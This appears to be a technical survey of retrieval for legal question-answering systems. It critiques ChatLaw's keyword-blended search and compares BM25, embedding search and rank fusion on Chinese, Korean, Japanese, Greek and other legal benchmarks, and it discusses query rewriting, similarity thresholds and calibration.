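| Provision | Question alone | "Eviction" blend | "Deposit" blend | Total of the blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before eviction | 0.960 | 0.996 | 0.388 | 1.384 |
| Refund when a lease ends early | 0.800 | 0.673 | 0.970 | 1.643 |
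| Maximum deposit | 0.280 | 0.094 | 0.922 | 1.016 |

Ranking by the question's embedding alone would put the rule on eviction notices first. The blends put the refund rule first because it is fairly close to both keywords. But if $\alpha$ were 2, the question would outweigh the keywords and the eviction rule would again rank first, with a score of 1.758 against 1.710 for the refund rule. Anyone rebuilding ChatLaw would have to find a good value of $\alpha$ by experiment.

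The method is an embedding search that uses keywords to adjust the question. It never checks whether a provision contains those keywords. Scaling the two blends to length 1 and adding them gives a single arrow, (1.384, 1.016), and searching with that arrow would return the provisions in the same order as the method does.

The method therefore has the usual strengths and weaknesses of embedding search, including trouble with article numbers. Each keyword adds one similarity to the total, so a badly chosen keyword has as much influence as a good one. Unlike BM25, the method also gives rare keywords no more weight than common ones.

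### ChatLaw's printed examples

Cui and colleagues print some questions with the provisions their system returned. For a question about a dismissal without explanation, the system returned two articles of China's Labor Contract Law: Article 41, which covers mass layoffs, and Article 37, which covers resignation by the employee.

Neither of these fits a worker whose employer dismissed them without giving a reason. Article 48 of the same law looks more useful. According to the translation in China Daily's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), an employer that unlawfully ends a contract must continue it if the worker demands this. If the worker doesn't want the job back, or the contract can't be continued, the employer must pay compensation.

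All three articles are about the end of an employment contract, so their embeddings are probably similar. They differ legally in who ended the contract and on what grounds. Keyword search might not have found Article 48 either, since the same terms for ending a contract probably recur throughout that part of the law.

For another question, about the misuse of someone's photograph, the system returned Article 1024 of the Civil Code, which protects reputation, and Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law of 2009. Article 36 makes people liable for infringing others' rights online and lets the victim ask the service provider to delete the material.

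The Tort Liability Law fits the subject, but it had been repealed about two and a half years before ChatLaw's paper came out. According to China Daily's translation, Article 1260 of the Civil Code repealed the law when the Code took effect on 1 January 2021. The legal database of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, labels it "Repealed Text". A user who cited it for any misuse after 2020 would be citing a repealed law.

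None of the four ways of combining results would prevent this error, because none of them takes account of dates.

For a third question, about fake goods, the system retrieved rules on second-hand sales and direct selling, which would help only if the seller had sold the goods in one of those ways. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but authors usually choose examples that show a system working well, so these results are not encouraging.

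### An Elo ranking of exam answers

The paper's main test used 2,000 questions from China's national judicial exam. Cui and colleagues ranked ChatLaw and other models by Elo rating, a system devised for chess. After each contest, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more for beating a higher-rated opponent. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of player A is

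$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A model rated 100 points above another has an expected score of 64% against it, with a draw counting as half a win. The rating shows how a model does against the others in the group, but not how many questions it answers correctly, so the best of several weak models would still have the highest rating.

The ranking also does not test the search, because it compares the models' answers rather than the provisions retrieved. The models differ in size and training as well. To test Algorithm 1, the researchers would have needed questions with known relevant provisions, on which they could compare the recall of the blended embeddings, the question's embedding alone and an ordinary keyword search. They report no such comparison and give no figures for the database searches they found unsatisfactory.

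A later version of the paper drops the algorithm and describes a different system. Its language model is a mixture of experts, in which only some parts process each token. Four agents, language models with separate roles, divide the work. One asks the user for missing facts. Another turns those facts into pairs of keywords, searches the internet and legal databases for current law, and has a language model judge whether each document is relevant. Cui and colleagues say this search corrects outdated law, but again report no test with the search switched off.

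## Do keywords or embeddings find the right law more often?

Which method works better depends on the task. In recent tests on statutes, good embedding models usually found more of the right articles than BM25, a keyword method, often by a wide margin. BM25 did better at finding similar court cases on a large Chinese benchmark, and the two methods tied on exam-style questions worded much like the law. Combining the two methods helped when they were about equally good and often hurt when one was much weaker.

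### Chinese cases, where BM25 leads

LeCaRD-v2, a test collection for finding similar court cases, has 55,192 candidate cases and 800 queries covering 50 criminal charges, according to the paper that introduced it, *LeCaRDv2* (2023). Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Learn*, used 700 of the queries to compare BM25 with a general embedding model, bge-m3, and two that had further training on legal text, SAILER and ReaKase-8B. The table shows their recall in percent.

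| Search | Legal training | Recall at 50 | at 100 | at 200 | at 500 | at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 38.3 | 48.8 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 77.3 |
| bge-m3 | No | 27.9 | 37.1 | 47.5 | 63.3 | 74.5 |
| SAILER | Yes | 19.2 | 28.3 | 41.2 | 63.5 | 78.9 |
| ReaKase-8B | Yes | 30.7 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 73.3 | 84.5 |

BM25 leads clearly in the first 200 results, but ReaKase-8B overtakes it at 500. A system like LuWen can put only a few texts into a prompt, so the top few results matter most. Results further down matter if the system has a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each result and reorders the list.

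Despite its legal training, SAILER found fewer relevant cases than the general-purpose model bge-m3 at every cutoff up to 200.

The answer key may also favour one method. Nobody can read 55,192 cases for every query, so relevance was judged only for a pool of likely candidates. If a search finds a relevant case outside the pool, it counts as a wrong result. *LeCaRDv2* describes a pooling strategy meant to capture diverse cases, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

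### How much of a judgment the embedding covers

Another possible reason for BM25's lead is the length of court judgments. BM25 counts words in the whole text, but many embedding models process only the beginning.

*ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (2026) compared keyword and embedding searches in COLIEE, an annual competition in legal search and reasoning. In Task 1, each query is a Canadian Federal Court decision with its citations removed, and the system has to find the cases that the decision cited. An embedding search of the first 512 tokens of each judgment had a recall of 43.5%, compared with 57.8% for a fusion of BM25 keyword searches. Those 512 tokens, about 380 words, are mostly boilerplate, so the embedding contained almost nothing about the case. Embedding the full judgment raised recall to 61.1%, and fusing that search with BM25 raised it to 64.9%.

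In a separate run, better settings also raised BM25's recall from 57.0% to 63.0%, almost entirely through the setting for text length. A lead of a few points for either method may therefore reflect more careful tuning.

SAILER's weak results on LeCaRD-v2 may have a similar cause, since models of its type can usually process at most 512 tokens. This explanation fits bge-m3 less well, because it can process much longer texts.

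Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, describe another entry in the same task. They took the top 1,000 results each from BM25 and an embedding search. Together, the two lists contained 99.1% of the cited cases in their development set.

The training corpus has only 7,708 cases, so the combined list could hold up to a quarter of them, which makes near-perfect recall easier to reach. Alshehri and colleagues also don't report recall separately for each list, so the figure doesn't show how much either search added to the other.

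Choosing five cases from that list was the hard part. The team's best official entry scored an F1 of 0.314 and ranked 11th of 54 submissions, while the winner scored 0.422. Fusion did help with this step. On the development set, F1 rose from 0.165 when the reranker used only BM25 scores to 0.276 when it also used embedding similarities, rank fusion scores and measures of shared words. The two most useful features in the final reranker were both rank fusion scores.

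### Korean statutes, where embeddings lead

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested search on 876 questions about fire safety that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. The correct results were the provisions officials had cited in their replies, which the system had to find among 4,467 passages from 131 statutes and regulations.

| Search | Recall at 10 | at 20 | at 50 |
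|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 48.7% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| The same, fused with BM25 | 45.1% | 56.2% | 68.6% |
| bge-m3 | 53.8% | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| The same, fused with BM25 | 49.8% | 60.0% | 71.8% |

On LeCaRD-v2, bge-m3 scored ten points below BM25 at a cutoff of 50, but here it scores more than 30 points above BM25. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the texts, the questions or how the researchers set up the searches.

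Rank fusion lowered recall at every cutoff, by about four points at 10 and one point or less at 50. Chae and colleagues suggest that BM25's ranking was too weak and mostly added noise.

Both methods also miss some provisions that are linked to the question only through another law. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area that determines if a storey is a "windowless floor", which decides what fire equipment it needs. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor but leaves the definition of floor area to a decree under the Building Act. The second decree has little to do with fire safety in wording or meaning. Chae and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to provisions cited by the first results. This raised recall at 10 from 48.7% to 53.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% for bge-m3.

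### Four sets of questions about statutes

Liu, Zhuge and Chen (2026), in *LEXPATH*, ran the same searches on four very different tests:

- **STARD** has 1,543 questions from members of the public who wanted legal advice, and 55,348 Chinese articles to search.
- **LexRAG** has 1,013 consultations in the form of a dialogue, and 17,228 Chinese articles.
- **StatuteRAG** has 1,361 true-or-false questions, which the researchers made from a training manual for market regulators, and 56,982 Chinese articles.
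- **COLIEE** has 965 yes-or-no questions from the Japanese bar exam, and only the 725 articles of Japan's Civil Code.

Each score is recall at 5 on the fifth of the questions held back for testing.

| Search | STARD | LexRAG | StatuteRAG | COLIEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.5% | 13.7% | 72.3% | 73.9% |
| bge-m3 | 47.5% | 23.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| BM25 and bge-m3 fused | 45.7% | 20.5% | 77.8% | 79.8% |

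Scores in different columns are hard to compare, because finding an article among 725 is much easier than finding it among 55,000. LexRAG is also hard because a question can depend on earlier turns in the dialogue. In one dialogue, the user's last question is what they can do if "he" impounds the vehicle, and only the earlier turns mention that the car is on finance and that the dispute is about its insurance.

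On the two sets of questions from the public, bge-m3 scored about ten points higher than BM25, and fusion did worse than bge-m3 alone. On the professional and exam questions, bge-m3 and BM25 differed by only about one question, and fusion added five to six points.

The choice of embedding model mattered as much as the choice between keywords and embeddings. The ChatLaw team's embedding model found 14.7% of the relevant articles on STARD, less than half of what BM25 found. This test used only the plain question, not ChatLaw's blend of question and keywords, but the result is another reason to doubt ChatLaw's search. When Liu and colleagues trained a general Chinese model on questions from each test, its recall rose from 46.0% to 55.3% on STARD and from 69.8% to 89.7% on StatuteRAG.

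The complete system, LexPath, reached 56.3%, 32.5%, 93.0% and 86.2% on the four tests. Better search didn't always produce better answers. It did on StatuteRAG, where GPT-5.5 answered 80.6% of the questions correctly without search, 84.3% with BM25 and 87.9% with LexPath. But on LexRAG, GPT-5.5's answers contained fewer of the expected keywords with any search method than without search. When a search misses two thirds of the relevant articles, much of what it adds to the prompt is probably a distraction.

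The results in the Japanese column are also relevant to Chinese search, because neither language puts spaces between words. In COLIEE's statute task, Alshehri and colleagues avoided splitting words wrongly by cutting every text into overlapping pairs of characters, so that a four-character term becomes three pairs. They then used BM25 to search for shared pairs. The three versions of their system found between 94% and 98% of the relevant articles, though one version also used embeddings, and the legal code they searched is small.

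### Does the wording of the question explain the difference?

These results suggest using keywords for questions worded like the law and embeddings for questions that describe a problem in ordinary language.

The rule is plausible because some questions contain none of the relevant legal terms. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalMALR*, collected 118 difficult Chinese questions, many of them from users of a commercial legal service. One asks whether someone who ate a protected animal while starving will be punished. The wording suggests wildlife law, but the answer depends on the defence of necessity in criminal law. Another concerns a "back-to-back clause", a builders' term, not used in the statutes, for a payment that depends on what a third party does.

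Keyword search is unlikely to find the right law for either question. Embedding search may fail too, since the first question also resembles wildlife law in meaning. Li, Xie and colleagues did not run BM25 on this set, so their results on it can't show which method finds the right law more often. For the STARD questions, they list recall at 10 of 39.4% for BM25 and 75.8% for a recent embedding model with a reranker, though some of that gap is due to the reranker.

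The results for older embedding models in the same list weaken the rule. RoBERTa found 39.1% of the relevant articles for these questions, about the same as BM25, while SAILER found 30.5% and coCondenser 16.0%. A model trained on STARD's own questions found 60.6%. The questions were equally informal in every case, so ordinary wording favours embedding search only if the embedding model is good enough.

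Embeddings can beat keyword search even when the queries are legal writing. *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (2026) used text from Saudi courts as queries. BM25, a keyword-search method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.361, compared with 0.849 for the best embedding model. This measure scores each query 1 if the first correct article is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores.

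Keyword search depends on how closely the query resembles the text it has to find, and two legal texts can be worded very differently. A court's account of a family dispute describes who did what, whereas a statute states a general rule. LeCaRD-v2 and the Canadian task match cases with other cases, so the query and the text to be found both describe facts and probably share many words.

Two bar exams show the same contrast. The Japanese questions ask whether a statement about the Civil Code is correct, and BM25 tied with bge-m3 on them. The Greek questions describe events. In one, a pharmacist refuses to give medicine to a heart patient because of a personal quarrel, and a third person takes it by force. The relevant articles concern attempted homicide by omission and the defence of others. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from 6,308 articles on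 283 such questions. Recall at 100 was 36% for BM25 and 77% for Google's Gemini-001 embedding model. Exact matching is also harder in Greek because word endings change a great deal.

### When the question names a law

Keyword search may miss the right article even when the question names the law. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a trader called Zhao kept selling contaminated food after being criminally punished. The question is whether this is a "serious circumstance" under the regulations that implement the Food Safety Law. The first three keyword results all contained "Food Safety Law", but none was the article that defines serious circumstances. The law's name appears in so many food regulations that it barely narrows the search.

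Embedding search makes the opposite mistake of returning articles that are close in meaning but have a different legal effect. Another question was whether an administrative appeal should be suspended when the person who filed it goes missing. The embedding search returned articles on terminating an investigation and on when enforcement is not suspended.

Using the name of a law as a filter may be better. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) describes a system that combines the results of three searches, then ranks articles from the act named in the question so much higher that, according to the paper, it in effect searches only that act. In Zhao's case, this would have excluded the wrong result that came from rules on salt, but not the other two wrong results, which came from the right regulations.

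### When fusion helps and when it hurts

An older study, *Know When to Fuse* (Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis, 2024), tested fusion with weak and strong embedding models on the same questions. The questions were in French and about Belgian law, and the collection contained 27,942 articles. The embedding models were small even for 2024, with about 110 million parameters.

On 201 legal questions, an embedding model trained only on general French questions found 18.4% of the relevant articles in its first ten results, and BM25 found 23.2%. Combining the two rankings raised recall to 26.2%. After further training on about 1,500 legal questions, the embedding model alone found 59.5%, and combining its ranking with the same BM25 results reduced recall to 48.5%.

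Louis and colleagues tried 88 combinations of models and fusion methods. Before the legal training, 72 did better than each model they combined. Afterwards only 27 did, and 23 of those used weights tuned on legal questions. With a tuned weight, BM25 and the trained model together found 61.9%, slightly more than the trained model alone. But the researchers may have tuned the weight on the same 201 questions, so the gain might not appear on new ones.

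The next table lists these results with the recent ones, sorted by the size of the gap between the two methods, regardless of which did better.

| Test | BM25 minus embeddings | Fusion minus the better method |
|---|---|---|
| StatuteRAG | −0.2 | +5.3 |
| Japanese bar exam | +0.5 | +6.0 |
| Canadian cases, full text | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Belgian law, general model | +4.8 | +3.0 |
| STARD | −9.9 | −1.8 |
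| LexRAG | −9.9 | −3.1 |
| Canadian cases, first 512 tokens | +14.3 | +1.1 |
| Korean fire safety, bge-m3 | −30.4 | −4.0 |
| Belgian law, legally trained model | −36.3 | −11.0 |

The figures are percentage points of recall. The cutoffs vary from test to test, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, fusion beat both searches when they were within five points of each other, but did worse than embeddings alone when embeddings led by ten points or more. Fusion helped slightly even in the one test where BM25 had a large lead.

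Rank fusion gives a first place in a weak list as much credit as a first place in a strong one. Each list can correct the other's mistakes if they are about equally good and make different ones, but if one is much worse, its mistakes push good results down. Weighting the lists appropriately can reduce this effect.

The Saudi results fit this pattern too, with a best fused score of 0.740 compared with 0.849 for embeddings alone. Fusion lowered the score for family law, but for the law of evidence, where every method did badly, it ranked the first correct article higher than either search did alone.

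A small test can also mislead developers about which method is better. Louis and colleagues compared BM25 with bge-m3 on two sets of about 200 questions from the same collection. bge-m3 led by 30.6% to 23.2% on one set, but BM25 led by 36.7% to 32.5% on the other.

### Rewriting the question for keyword search

If keyword search fails because people don't use legal terms, a language model can add them to the question before the search. For the tenant who wrote "My landlord won't give back my deposit", it might add "lessor", "security", "refund" and "termination of lease". BM25 could then find the invented Article 12, which shares no words with the original question.

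| Test | Measure | BM25 | BM25 with rewriting | Embeddings without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek bar exam | Recall at 100 | 36% | 60% | 67% (Qwen3-8B) |
| STARD | Recall at 5 | 37.5% | 47.6% | 47.5% (bge-m3) |
| LexRAG | Recall at 5 | 13.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% (bge-m3) |
| StatuteRAG | Recall at 5 | 72.3% | 81.7% | 72.5% (bge-m3) |
| LeCaRD-v2 | Recall at 100 | 48.8% | 50.6% | 42.1% (ReaKase-8B) |

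Rewriting the questions removed BM25's disadvantage on both sets of questions from the public. It helped least on LeCaRD-v2, probably because case descriptions already share much of their wording with other cases. Tao and colleagues had a language model invent and test rewriting rules over up to 500 steps. The best rules raised average recall from 58.7% to 61.6%, compared with 60.5% for three rules written by people. The tests used different models to rewrite the questions, which may also explain some of the differences in their results.

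On STARD, BM25's recall depended on how the question was rewritten. Just rephrasing the question raised recall to 41.4%. HyDE, in which the model writes an imaginary passage that would answer the question, raised it to 45.6%. The 47.6% in the table comes from Liu and colleagues' method. Their model identifies the issue, the rule, how the rule applies and the conclusion, then extracts legal keywords from this analysis and adds them to the question.

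This takes time. Plain BM25 needed 0.33 seconds per question, and BM25 with this analysis needed 6.78.

The model can also add wrong terms. For a question about when to pay interest on a loan, it produced useful phrases such as "repayment of the loan", but also "Contract Law, Article 205". The correct provision is Article 674 of the Civil Code, so the model apparently drew on the repealed Contract Law. If the library still contains repealed statutes, such a keyword could make the search return one. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping the original question and running a separate embedding search that doesn't use the new keywords.

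In the ablation, once the embedding model had been trained, adding plain BM25 keyword search lowered recall. On STARD, the full system, which adds terms to the user's query for keyword search, had a recall of 56.3%. Recall was 55.7% without keyword search and 55.0% with keyword search that used only the user's own words. The order was the same on LexRAG and StatuteRAG, though the differences are small.

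The most elaborate version of rewriting is the loop that Beta and colleagues built for the Greek exam:

1. A language model writes a keyword query from the question and the facts.
2. BM25 returns 100 articles.
3. The model reads them and keeps those that might help.
4. It writes a new query from a different legal angle, using what it has kept. The cycle runs up to ten times, and articles kept in more rounds rank higher.

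Recall at 10 rose from 16% with plain BM25 to 30% with a single rewrite and 52% with the loop. The embedding model Gemini-001 reached 48% without rewriting, which was not significantly different from the loop statistically. At 100 results, Gemini-001 was ahead, at 77% to 67%. Besides improving the keywords, the loop uses a language model to read and filter hundreds of articles. A fairer comparison would use the same language model to read and filter the embedding results.

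Rewriting also helps embedding search, though usually less. In the Greek test, one rewrite raised Qwen3-8B's recall at 100 from 67% to 73%. LegalMALR rewrites a question in up to four rounds, for example by splitting it into several issues or stating conditions that the user left out, and then merges the results from all the searches. With about 14 results per question, this raised recall from 78.5% to 84.0% on STARD and from 63.2% to 74.8% on the 118 difficult questions.

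The rewrites vary from run to run, so two people who ask the same question could get different laws. Li, Xie and colleagues ran the system eight times on each question in a sample from STARD, before they trained it to choose better rewrites. Average recall was 87.3% counting only the best run for each question and 75.1% counting only the worst.

### What this means for keyword-first ordering

None of these studies tests LuWen's rule, which lists every keyword result before any embedding result, but their BM25 scores still give a good idea of its effect. If the keyword search returns at least five texts, the rule's first five results are the first five keyword results, so recall at 5 is the same as for keyword search alone, however good the embedding search is.

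On the STARD questions, which are probably the closest to what LuWen's users ask, keyword-first search would score 37.5%, compared with 45.7% for fusion and 47.5% for bge-m3 alone. On the Korean questions, recall at 10 would be 23.4% instead of 49.8% or 53.8%. Even on the professional and exam questions, where BM25 was as good as embeddings, the rule would lose the five or six points that fusion added. It looks best for finding similar cases, since BM25 found more in the first 200 results on LeCaRD-v2 than any of the embedding models, though Tao and colleagues did not test fusion there.

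The estimate assumes that LuWen's keyword search works like BM25 on full texts, but LuWen searches short keys. These contain fewer words to match, so the keyword list may often have fewer than five entries and leave room for embedding results. Keyword search also has fewer chances to find the right text.

A question that cites an article by number hardly needs a ranking, though it is the strongest argument for putting keywords first. A fixed text pattern can recognise "Article 8 of the Wage Payment Act", and the system can fetch that article directly and put it at the top. It can then rank everything else by a weighted sum of keyword and embedding scores. Each of LuWen's separate libraries could have its own weights, with more for keywords in the case library and more for embeddings in the libraries of laws and common questions. Setting those weights would take a few hundred real questions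 with known answers, which would also show whether keyword-first ordering lowers LuWen's retrieval accuracy as much as these tests suggest.

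## What does a similarity threshold change, and what should happen when nothing passes it?

A similarity threshold determines which embedding results reach the language model. A higher threshold excludes more irrelevant law but also more relevant law, and a value that suits one embedding model or library may be useless for another. If nothing passes, a system can search more widely, ask the user for more facts, decline to answer, or answer from the model's memory. Answering from memory loses the protection that retrieval is meant to provide. Even texts that pass may not contain the law needed to answer the question, and in tests, language models often answered anyway when that law was missing.

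### Six texts and four cut-offs

Suppose a tenant asks, "My landlord kept my deposit because of a scratched floor. Is that allowed?" An embedding search of an invented library gives these similarities:

| Text | Similarity | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted deductions from a deposit | 0.82 | Yes |
| Deadline for refunding a deposit | 0.71 | Yes |
| Maximum deposit for a tenancy | 0.69 | No |
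| Ordinary wear and tear in a rented home | 0.58 | Yes |
| Repairs that a landlord must carry out | 0.55 | No |
| Insurance of bank deposits | 0.40 | No |

Recall here is the share of the relevant texts that the system keeps. Precision is the share of the kept texts that are relevant.

| Cut-off | Texts kept | Relevant texts kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
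| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |

A cut-off of 0.6 excludes the rule on wear and tear, which may well decide whether a scratched floor justifies keeping the money. A cut-off of 0.7 is better than 0.6 here, because it keeps the same relevant texts and drops the irrelevant one. A cut-off of 0.57 would keep all three relevant texts and only one irrelevant text. Separating the relevant texts from the irrelevant ones would take a better ranking, because the irrelevant rule on maximum deposits scores higher than the rule on wear and tear.

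Missing a relevant text is often worse than retrieving a useless one, which the model can ignore. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) describes an extreme case from the COLIEE competition's task on Japanese statutes. The system found every necessary article, but judging by its score, only about one in 20 of the articles it returned was needed. It still answered 78 of 82 questions correctly, the highest accuracy in the task. Without reranking the articles, it answered 73 correctly.

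Surplus texts can do harm, though. In the Chinese STARD tests, retrieved articles made a model worse at predicting criminal charges. A threshold may also filter less than its value suggests. *GuidedRAG* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.83 to balance precision and recall, but its standard RAG system still retrieved an average of a quarter of the collection as false positives.

### Why 0.8 means different things

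*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on 1,379 pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but their scores fell in very different ranges. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The next table shows the effect of applying the same cut-off to the scores from four of the models.

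| Embedding model | Pairs that pass 0.8 | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Training causes some of this difference. The loss used in contrastive learning divides each similarity by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a matching text whose similarity is 0.05 higher than a mismatch's gets $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148, times the weight. The loss can therefore be low even when unrelated texts have high similarities. According to Hugging Face's *bge base en* page, this temperature is why the original BGE models' similarities lie roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.6 would filter out almost nothing. Version 1.5 reduces the problem.

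Calibration translates a model's similarities into a scale that people can interpret. One of the formulas that Tacheny tested is

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to pairs that people have rated. With the invented values $a = 20$ and $b = -15$ for one model, a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.73. With $a = 20$ and $b = -17$ for another, it becomes 0.27.

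Calibration never reverses the order of two results, so it can't move the rule on wear and tear above the one on maximum deposits. The precision of gte-base rises in the table because a calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to a much higher cosine, so fewer pairs reach it. The calibrated scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it. On two other sets of sentence pairs, rated under different instructions, the calibrated scores did not match people's ratings.

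Similarity scores also vary between libraries. In a library devoted to tenancy, nearly every entry resembles a question about a deposit, so irrelevant texts may score highly. In LuWen, an entry such as "Boss is withholding my salary: where can I complain?" is worded like a user's question and will probably score higher than an equally relevant statute. Using one threshold for all six libraries could therefore admit irrelevant common questions and exclude relevant laws. LuWen's report does not give the threshold's value.

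### Setting the threshold on labelled questions

Developers can set a threshold by testing it on questions with known answers:

1. They collect real questions, including some that the library can't answer.
2. A lawyer marks the relevant texts for each question.
3. The system searches the library and records every similarity.
4. The developers count the relevant texts lost and the irrelevant texts kept at each possible cut-off.
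5. They choose a cut-off and check it on questions that they did not use to choose it.

HuixiangDou's developers did something similar to decide when their software-support assistant should reject a question. According to HuixiangDou's *Precision Result*, they labelled 2,302 questions from software users and developers by whether each was relevant to the knowledge base. The best cut-off was 0.41 with one embedding model and 0.34 with another, bge-large-zh-v1.5. The second value is far below the 0.8 to 0.9 that BGE's developers give as examples for filtering similar sentences. The newer model version and the way the software converts distances into scores may each explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, copying a cut-off from another system is risky.

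Combining keyword and embedding scores made HuixiangDou worse at deciding which questions to reject. F1 was 63.85 with both scores and 70.62 with only the embedding score, using the same embedding model. A combined score may rank texts well and still be a poor measure of whether any of them is relevant.

The best cut-off also depends on how harmful each error is. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, scores legal systems by

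$$\text{cost}=k\times\text{wrong citations}+\text{needless reviews},$$

where a needless review means sending a question to a person although the system had the right authority, and $k$ is how many needless reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. Suppose that, per 100 questions, a cut-off of 0.6 leads to 12 wrong citations and 4 needless reviews, while 0.7 leads to 6 and 20. If $k$ is 1, the lower cut-off costs less (16 against 26). If $k$ is 5, the higher one does (50 against 64). Demir knows of no study that has measured $k$ for legal research, and it is probably higher for a tenant with no lawyer than for a lawyer who will read the case anyway.

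A cut-off that works well in development may also do worse on new questions. *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* describes a team that submitted three sets of results to guard against this. One used 0.547, the cut-off that had done best in the team's own tests, and the others used 0.400 to find more cases and 0.700 to avoid wrong ones.

### Four responses to an empty result

An empty result doesn't show why the search failed. The library may not contain the relevant law, the search may not have matched the law's wording, or the question may be too vague.

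**Searching more widely** can help when the system holds the relevant text but failed to match it. The system can lower the threshold, search every library or rewrite the question in legal terms. In the tenancy example, a system that found nothing at 0.85 could try again at 0.57 and find all three relevant texts. Rewriting helped keyword search find more of the right articles for the STARD questions, though that test covered all questions, not just those that had returned nothing. A wider search also brings in more irrelevant law, and it can't find a local housing rule that nobody has added to the library.

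**Asking the user** helps when a fact is missing. "Can they fire me for this?" is easier to search once the user says what happened and where. But language models often don't ask. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study that deliberately left details out of its prompts, in which models made up the missing facts and answered without saying so 41.1% of the time. A person without a lawyer may not know which facts matter, so a specific question, such as whether the employee was still on probation, will probably help more than a general request for "more details".

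**Declining to answer** is the most cautious response. The system in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), which answers questions about tax documents, declines whenever the highest similarity is below a set threshold. The rule is easy to inspect and takes almost no extra computation. However, the system declines in the same way whether the question is badly worded or the library lacks the answer. A useful reply would therefore list what the system searched and suggest where else to look.

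**Answering from memory** always gives the user an answer, which may well be correct. But the user can't tell when it's wrong, especially if it looks like an answer with sources. A system that does this should at least state that it found no supporting law.

### Three models in place of a search

*Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agent for Trustworthy Legal Question Answering in Judicial Forensics* (Xi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested an elaborate way of reusing stored answers. The study used 16,182 Chinese legal questions with standard answers, on subjects such as civil, labour and marriage law. Four fifths of the question-answer pairs went into the knowledge base, with the legal basis for each answer, and the rest served as test questions.

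The system uses the embedding model m3e-base to compute the similarity between a new question and the entries. If the similarity exceeds 0.6, one language model writes a short answer from the retrieved entries and cites the law. Otherwise, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each write an answer without retrieved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores the three answers for correctness, legality, completeness, clarity and faithfulness, and the system returns the one with the highest score. People review good answers before the system adds them to the knowledge base.

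The next table shows F1, measured by how many characters an answer shares with the standard one.

| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2682 | 0.2740 | 0.2864 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.2235 | 0.2434 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.3352 | 0.3584 | 0.3612 |

Retrieval improved every model's score, and the fallback improved it further. The fallback added only 0.0028 for DeepSeek. It added more for GPT-4o and Qwen3, perhaps because it sometimes replaced their answers with DeepSeek's. Without retrieval, choosing among the three models scored 0.3440, only 0.0088 higher than DeepSeek alone.

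Xi and colleagues do not report how many questions used the fallback, but a rough estimate is possible if those questions were otherwise typical and the retrieval-only system answered them from memory. Replacing all of Qwen3's answers with the chosen ones would have raised its F1 by about 0.152, from 0.1923 to 0.3440. The fallback added 0.0199, or 13% of that increase, which suggests that it handled a similar share of the questions. The same calculation gives 16% for GPT-4o and 32% for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's figure depends on a tiny difference.

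The way the system indexed its entries mattered more than the fallback. Embedding only the question in each entry gave an F1 of 0.3217, and adding the standard answer gave 0.3428. Adding a more conversational version of the answer gave 0.3584. The last figure equals DeepSeek's score with retrieval, so the test probably used DeepSeek. If so, searching by question alone was worse than not searching, since DeepSeek scored 0.3352 without retrieval.

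The study tested only one threshold, 0.6, so it does not show what a different value would change. That value may also be low for m3e-base. In a discussion begun by firdota (2023), *请问计算相似性的时候,用向量的欧式距离还是内积比较好呢?*, a user asked why the model's cosine similarities were all so high, and its developers replied that it had a calibration problem. Some unhelpful entries may therefore have passed the threshold.

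The evidence that the answers became more trustworthy is weaker still:

- **Hallucinations.** The abstract claims a reduction, but Xi and colleagues did not count fabricated citations or unsupported claims. Shared characters are a poor substitute, because an answer that gives two years instead of three has almost the same characters as the correct one.
- **Grading.** Gemini chose the fallback answers and also graded the final ones on the same five criteria. Its grades therefore favour the fallback. They rose only from 0.953 to 0.954 for DeepSeek anyway.
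- **Human review.** The abstract also credits an ablation with confirming the value of reviewed updates. The published ablation tests only retrieval and the use of several models.

### Similar text that doesn't contain the answer

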